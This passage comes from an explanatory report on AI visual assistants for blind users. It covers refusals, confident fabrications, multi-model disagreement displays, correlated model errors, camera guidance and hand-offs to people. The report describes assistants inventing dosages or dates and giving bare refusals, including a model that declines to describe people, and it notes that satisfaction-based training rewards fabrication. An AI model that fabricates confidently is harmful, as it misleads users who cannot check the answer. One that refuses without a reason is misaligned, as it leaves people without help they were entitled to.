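People were most satisfied with true answers, then with fabricated ones, and least with refusals, even though they recognized the fabricated answers as less accurate. When a system refused twice, explaining the refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four times, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Average satisfaction was still slightly lower among people who got two explained refusals than among those who got no refusals (3.21 against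 3.38). People with a stronger preference for definite answers judged refusing systems more harshly and were worse at telling true answers from fabricated ones.

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study could compare a fabricated answer about health or law with what they already knew. A blind person who hears a fabricated expiration date usually can't do this, so satisfaction would probably differ less between true and fabricated answers, and a refusal would look even worse. This is one more reason not to train an assistant on users' satisfaction alone.

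*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI's abstention changed how people treated its later advice, but in opposite directions for different users. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, received the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group learned in advance that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and for two of the decisions it displayed "No advice available." The other group got advice every time. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

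Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, announced abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. That drop was too small to be statistically reliable, but the difference between the two groups was reliable. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who trust their own judgment find it tiring to weigh advice repeatedly, and that a few abstentions give them a rest.

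All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results can't show whether telling people that an AI abstains makes them better at rejecting wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random, so participants who became more receptive were responding to a policy it did not follow. Users may become just as receptive to an assistant that falsely claims to answer only when it is sure. Even an assistant that does abstain when unsure still gives some wrong answers, as happened in Hong and Kacorri's experiment.

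The participants had also chosen an option before the AI advised or declined, so they lost little when it declined. A blind person asking what flavor a drink is may have no first guess to fall back on, and so may be more like the less confident group, whose acceptance tended to fall.

People who can get the answer elsewhere may do so when an assistant says "I don't know." *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes the early use of AVA, an AI tool for research on policy and development. When the evidence was insufficient, AVA stated this, gave a short reason and pointed the user elsewhere. One user found even these replies very useful. Another said that if they kept coming, "I'm just going to go and use Google." This user and one other participant saw the replies as a limitation of the system instead of a sign of care. Abstention delayed the user who mentioned Google by a few seconds. A blind user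 with an unreadable label has no equivalent of Google, and may have to wait for a person or do without.

### After a confident error

When blind people discover that an assistant has invented something, they tend to doubt everything else it tells them. One interviewee in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* lost all trust after a fabricated answer, because there was no easy way to tell which parts of a description were real. Losing all trust is poorly calibrated, because the user then rejects correct answers too. Others in the study made the opposite mistake and blamed small errors on the camera instead of the assistant.

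MacLeod and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they told participants what some of the miscaptioned pictures really showed. One man, a software developer who had trusted the captions, said he had little confidence in them if one could be that wrong. He still preferred more information, even if it might be wrong, and wanted to decide for himself what to believe. The woman who would have shared the skateboarder tweet preferred to get less information and be able to rely on it. Both choices are reasonable, but his requires some way of deciding which captions to believe, and he had believed the wrong ones until the researchers corrected them.

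Restoring trust is harder for people who can't check a model's answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's acceptance of a model's predictions depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence it stated. Sighted users can regain trust by seeing the model be right again. Blind users get much less of this feedback, so they have to rely more on the model's stated confidence, which a confident error discredits.

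No published experiment appears to have tracked how blind users' trust changes after an assistant confidently gives a wrong answer, and whether that trust recovers. Wolczynski and colleagues never told participants whether the advice was right, so their experiment can't show this either. To measure it, researchers could let blind participants use an assistant for several days, tell them about one error, and then record how many correct answers they reject and how long they keep doing so.

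## Showing where several AI descriptions disagree

A blind user who has no other way to check an AI's description of a photo can compare it with descriptions from other models. Some people already do this by hand, running the same photo through two apps. Meng Chen, Akhil Iyer and Amy Pavel built a prototype that does it automatically, and tested it in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. The prototype collects descriptions of one photo from several vision-language models and tells the user where they differ. It doesn't need a model's internal confidence scores, which commercial models often don't provide, and it can flag one detail of a long description as doubtful without flagging the rest.

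### From nine descriptions to one

The user uploads a photo and types a question. The prototype then takes four steps:

1. It sends the photo and question three times each to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The three replies from one model can differ because models choose their words partly at random.
2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into single facts and groups the facts about the same thing. A "red shirt" and a "crimson top" count as the same fact, but an orange shirt conflicts with them.
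3. It joins conflicting facts with "or" and writes one merged description, starting with the most general information. Facts that only one description contained stay in.
4. It condenses the merged description into a summary with three headings: agreements, disagreements and unique mentions.

For a photo of a living room, the summary listed a disagreement about the main piece of furniture. Claude called it a bed, and Gemini called it an armchair or couch.

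In another example, the merged description mentions a white coffee table with "a marble or glass or wood top". Users can hear that plain form or choose one of three ways to indicate how many descriptions support each version.

| Form | Marble | Glass | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | marble | or glass | or wood |
| In words | moderately supported | poorly supported | very little support |
| Percentage | 56% | 33% | 11% |
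| Source count | 3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini | 3 of 3 Claude | 1 of 3 Gemini |

The source counts are the most informative. Claude mentioned glass every time, so the models do disagree, whereas wood appeared in only one of Gemini's replies. The percentages don't show this difference. Users can also easily mistake 56%, the share of descriptions that mentioned marble, for the chance that the table is marble.

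The worded form is also inconsistent. In the same example, the prototype labelled glass "poorly supported" and a television "moderately supported", although each appeared in a third of the descriptions. Four participants found the worded form ambiguous. Only two ranked it first, compared with five for the source counts, four for the percentages and four for the plain form.

### What participants caught

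The 15 blind and low-vision participants all already used similar AI tools. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. The researchers picked nine difficult images, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit, and wrote a question for each. Three images were hard for models to interpret, such as a crowded map and a washing machine panel. Three were poor photos, including one of medication. The other three raised questions of taste, such as whether a shirt and pants matched.

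Each participant judged three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined display, which showed the merged description and the summary. They had up to four minutes per image to name anything unreliable, meaning a false claim, a speculative claim that the picture could not confirm, or an opinion. The researchers then checked the reports of false and speculative claims against the pictures.

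| | Single description | List of nine | Combined display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Checked reports that were right | 18 of 23 (78%) | 69 of 86 (80%) | 91 of 104 (88%) |
| Perceived reliability (of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants reported almost five times as many unreliable claims with the combined display, and a larger share of their reports were correct. If the display had only made them more suspicious in general, that share would probably have fallen.

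However, nine descriptions usually contain more false claims than one. If the single description correctly called a table marble, a participant who objected to "glass" in the combined display would have caught an error that the single description didn't make. The paper doesn't report how many unreliable claims each display contained, so unlike Hong and Kacorri's experiment, it can't show what share of them participants caught.

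Wrong reports also increased, from 5 with a single description to 17 with the list and 13 with the combined display. One image was a map of how many Americans trace their ancestry to each European country, and the question asked for ten of the numbers, so different descriptions picked different countries. One participant flagged the correct figure for Romania because only some models had mentioned it. The summary lists unique mentions under their own heading, but this doesn't show whether the other models disagreed or were describing something else.

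### Why single descriptions seemed unreliable

Participants made only 24 reports about single descriptions. The reason was a lack of detail in 13 of them, tentative wording in five, and experience with similar tools in four. One woman found a description of a graph very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although this image was among those that led to the most factual errors.

Another participant heard that a card "appears to be" a baseball card and later that it was from the Phillies. She asked why the description was tentative about the first point but definite about the second. According to the photo's caption, the card shows a Padres player, so the tentative claim was correct and the definite one was wrong.

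These habits work against short, honest answers. Suppose an assistant can read the brand on a pill bottle but not the dosage. If it gives only the brand, the answer may seem unreliable even though it is correct. If it adds a made-up dosage, the answer will seem thorough. Users can also be right to complain about missing detail. One participant faulted the description of the medication for leaving out the dosage and ingredients, the information she wanted.

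A short answer should therefore say what is missing and why, for example that the dosage is too blurred to read. The user then knows the assistant looked for it. This might not restore trust, since Huh and colleagues' raters trusted answers less when the answers expressed doubt. With only 24 reports, the study is too small to show how common each reason is.

### Whether the display calibrates trust

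Chen, Iyer and Pavel argue that showing variations calibrates users' trust. Lower trust was appropriate for these difficult images. Participants had rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7, but they rated single descriptions of these images at 5.78. With the combined display, the rating was 3.93.

But calibrated trust also has to stay high when a description is right, and the study had no easy images to test this. In *Believing without Seeing*, random scores lowered belief in right and wrong answers alike. The accuracy of participants' reports suggests that the combined display was more selective, but that accuracy applies only to individual claims. A participant could correctly reject one claim and still lose too much trust in the rest of the description.

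Easy images are common in everyday use, and nearly all the first descriptions in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues were free of errors. Nine longer descriptions of the same photos would probably still differ on minor points, such as the shade of a sofa, and each "or" marking a difference could reduce trust in a description that was essentially right. One participant said that trivial differences would be fine, but the experiment didn't measure their effect on trust. Researchers could test this by adding photos that all the models describe correctly and checking whether reliability ratings for those descriptions stay high. No such follow-up with blind users appears to have been published by late 2026.

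### Errors that several models share

With the combined display, 112 of the 118 reports relied on an inconsistency between descriptions. Participants almost never questioned a claim that the descriptions agreed on, and one woman felt "pretty secure" about the list of agreements. If all the models make the same error, the display will present it as an agreement.

How often this happens depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are both wrong. If each model is wrong on a share *p* of questions, both are wrong on a share

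*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured this correlation for 17 open vision-language models answering questions about photos. It averaged 0.67 between models of the same family, such as two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.53 between models of different families. If two models from different families are each wrong on 25% of questions, a correlation of 0.53 means the second is wrong on 65% of the questions the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 25%. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because a faulty reference answer makes every model look wrong at once.

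If two models give different wrong answers, the user can still see that they disagree. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. At that rate, comparing the two models in the example would miss about 39% of the first model's errors, instead of 15% if the errors were independent. The leaderboard used multiple-choice questions, but a dosage can be misread in many more ways, so two models would probably match less often. The paper also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so newer models may make fewer errors but share more of them.

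Using models from different companies, as the prototype does, may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested open models on true and false text claims, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its hidden states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' error rates alone accounted for about half of this false agreement. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing a less similar one.

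Showing the disagreement would be better than taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. On 2.5% of the questions in one of Bugaud's tests, the majority outvoted the best model, which was usually right. The combined display would at least mention the minority answer, but participants tended to distrust claims that appeared in only one or two descriptions, so they might reject it anyway.

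### Pictures that contradict expectations

Models are especially likely to agree on a wrong answer when a picture shows a familiar thing with an unusual change. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five leading models pictures such as a five-legged animal and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models wrongly gave the answer for the normal version, such as three stripes for the logo, 75.7% of the time.

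Newer models have the same weakness. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pictures in which an object had an unusual number of parts. The models answered correctly for 49.5% of the pictures, and people for 97.5%. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual number. They did this much more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22–36%). If a blind person checks a coat that is missing a button, several models could therefore agree that it has them all.

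*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the expected wrong answer on 66.3% of altered medical pictures and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 56.8%. These rates add up to 123%, so both models must have given it on at least 23% of the pictures. Each model made other kinds of error about 2% of the time.

Researchers altered these pictures to mislead models, but most things people photograph look typical. The closest everyday cases may be a familiar medicine in an unusual strength, or a jar whose contents no longer match its label. These cases are probably uncommon, but a user would have a strong reason to ask about them.

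*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) suggests why models fail together. Blurring the part of a picture that a question was about left the model's prediction almost unchanged for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Different models also tended to ignore the same pictures. Models that answer from similar learned expectations are likely to give matching wrong answers. Most of the six models tested were small, and none was commercial.

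### Errors that comparison can expose

Models from different companies don't always fail in the same way. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on the direction of letters on eye charts. Most of Gemini's errors were answers of "right", most of Claude's were "down", and most of GPT's in thinking mode were "up". Comparing these three models' answers could expose many of the errors. Comparing Gemini with Grok would expose fewer, because most of Grok's errors in fast mode were also "right".

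*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also found little correlation between the errors that models with different architectures made on college-level questions with pictures. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), several vision-language models marked the fabricated parts of AI answers about pictures, and the researchers combined their votes. This method ranked first in three of a competition's four languages. The models also tended to disagree where human annotators disagreed. Users therefore have good reason to check an answer when models disagree, but much less reason to believe one just because models agree.

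Agreement is weakest as evidence when it comes from a single model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed a test in which GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the replies agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Questions about household photos are usually easier, but the result shows that a model can repeat an error many times, so the prototype's nine descriptions are closer to three opinions than to nine. The participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* who takes several photos of a can gives the model a new view of the label each time. The prototype sends the same photo each time, so its descriptions can't reveal anything the photo doesn't show.

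Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that can find some of the errors that models share. Each model judges both a claim and its opposite, for example that a washing machine's dial must turn left and that it must turn right. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, even if every other model does the same. On text claims, the check found 30% to 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared, depending on the test. The models were consistent in their remaining shared errors, so the check could not tell these from correct answers.

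### Listening to nine descriptions

Thirteen of the 15 participants said that the list of nine descriptions contained too much information. Screen reader users have to remember one description while listening to the next, whereas sighted readers can look back and forth between them. If each description had 160 words, the median length of Be My AI's replies in *Say It My Way*, the list would take almost five minutes to hear at 300 words a minute, longer than the study allowed per image. Some participants may have reported fewer errors with the list because they ran out of time.

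Fewer people complained about the merged description. Three participants felt overwhelmed by its details, and one of them found it distracting to keep track of all the alternatives. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary first, because it took them straight to the disagreements. Fourteen preferred seeing some form of variation to getting a single description.

When participants could try their own images, 14 of the 18 they chose involved high stakes, such as a medicine's dosage, a dishwasher's controls or the path of a tornado. Several participants also wanted to hear different opinions on matters of taste, where a disagreement doesn't mean that one model is wrong. One man who regularly posts photos was glad to learn that one model had described the subject of a picture as out of focus.

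The display was less useful for pictures of people. When the researchers tried some, GPT-4o refused to describe them and the other two models gave vague descriptions, so there was little to compare.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel suggest letting users set how much disagreement is worth hearing about, so that trivial differences are left out. This would save time on easy photos, but users might take no reported disagreement as confirmation, when it could also mean that all the models made the same error.

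## Asking for another photo or passing the question to a person

Comparing several descriptions of one photo can't recover a dosage that the photo doesn't show. The user has to ask someone who can see the bottle, or has to take more photos, which solved about two thirds of such problems in the *Say It My Way* diaries. An assistant that abstains for lack of evidence can therefore often still help, if it can tell the user what is missing and how to get it.

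### Which photos a second try could fix

*It's trained by non-disabled people* reports that GPT-4.1 identified 89% of products when the photo's only fault was rotation, 84% when it was bad framing and 78% when it was blur. When a photo was both blurred and rotated, the model identified 57%. People could recognize the products in all of these photos.

Each fault needs a different fix. Software can turn an upside-down photo the right way up without the user's help. Bad framing requires the user to move the camera, and blur usually requires a new photo, taken with a steadier hand or from farther away. About 59% of the faulty photos had more than one fault. In one blurred, rotated photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, half of the first letter was outside the frame, and all four models failed to identify the product. If an assistant mentions only one fault, the user's next photo may fail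 because of another.

### Saying which way to move the camera

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Right this way*, tested whether vision-language models can give directions for a better photo. They asked 26 people to look at about 1,400 VizWiz questions that crowd workers had marked unanswerable and judge whether moving the camera might have helped, and in which direction. The annotators agreed on a direction for 291 photos, agreed that no movement was likely to help for 230, and disagreed about the rest. Reframing could therefore make at least a fifth of these questions answerable, and the count excludes photos that needed better focus or light.

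The researchers added 300 questions that the photo already answered, bringing the total to 821. For each one, a model had to choose whether to leave the camera where it was, move it left, right, up or down, or answer "none of the other options", which meant that moving it would not help.

They then trained three open models on examples that they produced automatically:

1. Take a photo for which the model answers the question correctly, and in which the position of the relevant object is known.
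2. Crop the photo so that part of the object disappears on one side, and ask again.
3. If the answer is now wrong, label the example with the direction that would bring the missing part back. If it is still right, label it "leave it unchanged".
4. Pair other questions with unrelated photos, to provide examples in which no movement would help.

| Model | Right on all 821 questions | Right on the 291 that needed a direction |
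|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without this training | 60% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, before and after | 53% → 63% | 1% → 43% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, before and after | 42% → 58% | 10% → 44% |
| InstructBLIP 7B, before and after | 31% → 47% | 4% → 45% |

GPT-4o's overall score looks respectable because it was right about 83% of the time on questions that needed no direction. When the camera did have to move, GPT-4o usually failed to notice or chose the wrong direction, and it often confused a direction with its opposite. Someone who knew the object was cut off would be right 25% of the time by moving the camera in a random direction, and 39% of the time by always moving it left, the most common answer.

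By that standard, even the trained models' 43% to 45% is weak, although they pointed users in the opposite direction much less often. The larger LLaVA model also scored about 74% on the questions that needed no direction, which was worse than GPT-4o. A different training setup raised its score on directions to 52% but lowered its overall score to 54%.

The test is also easier than real life because it includes only photos on which the annotators agreed, and it never requires the models to combine two directions, say how far to move, or deal with focus, light or rotation. These models are all out of date, and newer ones probably do better. But an assistant that favored one wrong direction, as commercial models did with the letters on eye charts, would keep misleading its user in the same way.

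### Advice that comes after the photo

The 86 blind and low-vision people surveyed for *It's trained by non-disabled people* described the advice they get from existing apps. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring a barcode or object into view. Of the 41 people who commented on this, 27 had negative or mixed experiences. Some said it tried to fit the whole object into the frame when they cared about only a small part.

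Be My AI gives feedback on a photo after the user has taken it. Of 47 people who commented on this feedback, 26 found it useful. Others said that it identified a problem but not the solution. One, pointing out that many users have been blind since birth, wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". When a tool rejected a photo, only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why.

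Most respondents (63%) needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted. This took two to four minutes for 48% of all respondents and five to nine minutes for 20%. Those are long waits for a simple task like identifying what is in a can, so an AI assistant is not always a quick alternative to asking someone.

An app can fix some photo problems without the user's help. A totally blind respondent to the survey by Hanuschock and Silverman kept hearing that there wasn't enough light and suggested that the app turn on the phone's flashlight by itself.

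### Assistants that watch live video

An assistant that watches live video can give directions while the user is still moving the phone. On October 1, 2026, Google released one called Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live, the spoken version of its AI assistant. The user shares the phone's camera and asks questions aloud, and if the view isn't good enough, Gemini can tell the user to pan right, tilt down or step back (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*).

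According to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), Google recommends the feature for reading fine print, finding nearby objects, matching clothes and exploring unfamiliar rooms, but not for navigation. It runs on phones with Android 9 or later, and Google is rolling it out gradually. Google has not stated a separate price, and sharing the camera with Gemini Live has been free since May 2025.

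Google worked on the feature with Aira, a company that provides professional visual interpreters. Aira spent tens of thousands of hours interpreting data for it, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers tried the model. These figures don't measure how often the feature's directions are right, and no independent measurement appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest evidence is a user's report from May 2025 on an older version. *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* (SeasonKing, 2025) describes asking Gemini Live to find an earbuds case while panning quickly around a room. Gemini Live found the case only after several exchanges, when the phone was pointing straight at it from close up.

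Live video should make wrong directions less harmful, because the assistant can see whether the object is coming into view and correct itself. With single photos, a user whose next photo is also unreadable can't tell whether the direction was wrong, they moved too far, or the print was too small. But live video shows the company more of the user's home than a photo of one label does.

Even with better directions, users have no sign of which answers to doubt. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) summarizes a review of major commercial systems in the journal *Biomedical Engineering Letters*. The review found that these systems lack reliability cues, which would indicate how far to rely on each answer. They also lack "hazard interrupts", which would put warnings about danger ahead of the device's other speech. The review proposes a framework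 in which the way the person and the device work together depends on the task.

The lack of hazard warnings matters most to people who use an assistant while walking, which makers such as Google advise against, but the lack of reliability cues affects every task.

### Volunteers, interpreters and people who check the AI

Be My Eyes users can still call a volunteer, and SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) reports that the service reaches more than 150 countries. The app also has a directory of company services. Hilton guests in the United States and Canada have used it for live visual help since October 2024, according to Access Information News' *The Week's News in Access Information* (2026).

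Aira has connected BLV people with professional interpreters since 2015, and trains them to give objective descriptions and clear directions. Aira's *Introducing Project Astra* describes two ways in which these interpreters also check an AI:

- Access AI answers questions about uploaded photos, and anyone with a free account can use it. A user who wants a second opinion can request Aira Verify, in which an interpreter reviews the AI's answer and confirms or corrects it.
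- Aira AI is a live-video assistant built on a Google prototype. An interpreter monitors every call and can step in if something is wrong, and the caller can ask for the interpreter at any time.

Aira Verify depends on the user deciding that an answer needs checking, and someone who believes a wrong dosage has no reason to request a check. Having an interpreter monitor every call avoids this problem, but it takes up the interpreter's time even when the AI is right, so it probably saves little labor compared with having the interpreter answer. That may be practical only in a trial. Aira offers Aira AI for a limited period to testers who join a waiting list, and *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025) described it as a pilot when the companies announced it.

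Testers agree to share video and audio from their calls for AI development. They have 72 hours after each session to withhold the recordings, but leaving the program does not withdraw what they have already shared. Aira says it won't share calls that contain sensitive information, including prescription details, and that the program isn't intended for such uses. A tester with a question about a prescription label would need a different service. That page does not list a price or waiting time for ordinary calls.

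Running the AI on the phone would address part of the privacy problem. Envision (2026), which makes AI tools for BLV people, announced that it was working with Google and the chip designer Arm to describe scenes and answer visual questions on the device. A user could then ask about a letter without sending a photo of it to a company.

### When users choose a person

*It's trained by non-disabled people* surveyed respondents on when they would rely on AI and when on people. More than 45% would mostly or almost always use AI to read a medication label, although several of the tools warn against it. Fewer would do so to check for allergens (37%) or find an expiration date (28%). In a physical store, 55% leaned toward human help to find a particular product, because a person can often guess where it is.

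When safety mattered most, 54% of respondents leaned toward human help, and 44% did so when accuracy mattered most. On privacy, 56% preferred AI when they wanted to avoid embarrassment, but 47% preferred a person when they were worried about what might happen to their data. One respondent called the choice a "catch-22" because an AI service may store the photo and a person may copy down the information.

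People are not always the better source. According to SmarterArticles, Rudaiba Adnin and Maitraye Das of Northeastern University interviewed 19 blind people who valued Be My AI's descriptions as more thorough than those sighted helpers usually gave. Thoroughness is useful for a painting or a room, but for a medicine, where one number matters, accuracy is more important.

### One blurred medicine label and five responses

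A medicine label is private and dangerous to misread, so these preferences conflict. Suppose a blind man with a cold photographs a bottle of liquid medicine and asks how much to take. The photo shows the product name in large print. The directions are in small print, which is out of focus and continues around the side of the bottle. The directed dose is 10 ml, but nobody could read that from the photo.

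| Response | What the assistant might say | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answer | "Take 15 ml every four hours." | A wrong dose that sounds like a reading of the label |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Neither the dose nor the reason |
| Hedged guess | "It may be 15 ml, but the print is blurred." | A number, and a reason to doubt it |
| Instruction | "The directions are blurred and continue around the side. Hold the phone further away and turn the bottle slowly." | What is missing and what to do about it |
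| Hand-off | "I can't read the directions. Would you like to call a volunteer?" | The dose, once a person has read it to him |

The fabricated answer saves him from waiting, but he takes 50% more medicine than he should. He may never find out, since more than half of the survey's respondents said they rarely or never verified product descriptions with a sighted person. Some caught mistakes about medicines, but not always in time. One became suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy.

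The bare refusal avoids giving him a wrong dose, but without a reason he can't tell what to do next. It only protects him if the next source he tries is better, and that may be another app that makes up a number.

He could call a pharmacist to check the hedged guess, but the guess adds little because the pharmacist can work from the product name, which the assistant could read. If he has no one to call, he may take 15 ml because it is the only figure he has. A better reply would state the name confidently and give no number.

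The instruction keeps the question private and may get him the right dose, though it will probably take a few minutes and more than one photo. It can also fail in ways he can't detect. "Left" could refer to the camera or the bottle, and moving one has the opposite effect of moving the other. If he is holding the phone upside down, the left side of the photo is on his right. If he moves the wrong way, the next photo may show a different part of the label, such as the dose for children, and the assistant may read that out as the answer.

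A developer can choose instructions that work even when the model confuses directions. If the user keeps turning the bottle the same way, the whole label eventually passes the camera, whichever way he starts. Live video suits this well, because the assistant can tell him when to stop. It should also read out the heading above the dose, so that he knows whether the dose applies to adults. If two or three attempts fail, the assistant should offer to connect him with a person, because asking for more photos wastes his time.

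A volunteer can see the bottle, tell him how to turn it and read the directions aloud. To get this help, he has to be online, wait for someone to answer and let a stranger see what he is taking. The volunteer can also make a mistake, as at least one VizWiz worker did with the oven temperature, and is usually not qualified to say whether the medicine is safe with his other tablets. A pharmacist can answer that, and may not need to see the bottle.

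For prescriptions, he may be able to avoid the camera's problems. Some respondents to the survey used ScripTalk, which identifies a medicine from a radio tag. AARP's *Talking Labels Aid the Blind with Prescriptions* describes Spoken Rx, which reads prescription labels aloud through the free app of the pharmacy chain CVS. Services like these work only for medicines from pharmacies that offer them, so they won't help with cold medicine he bought at a supermarket.
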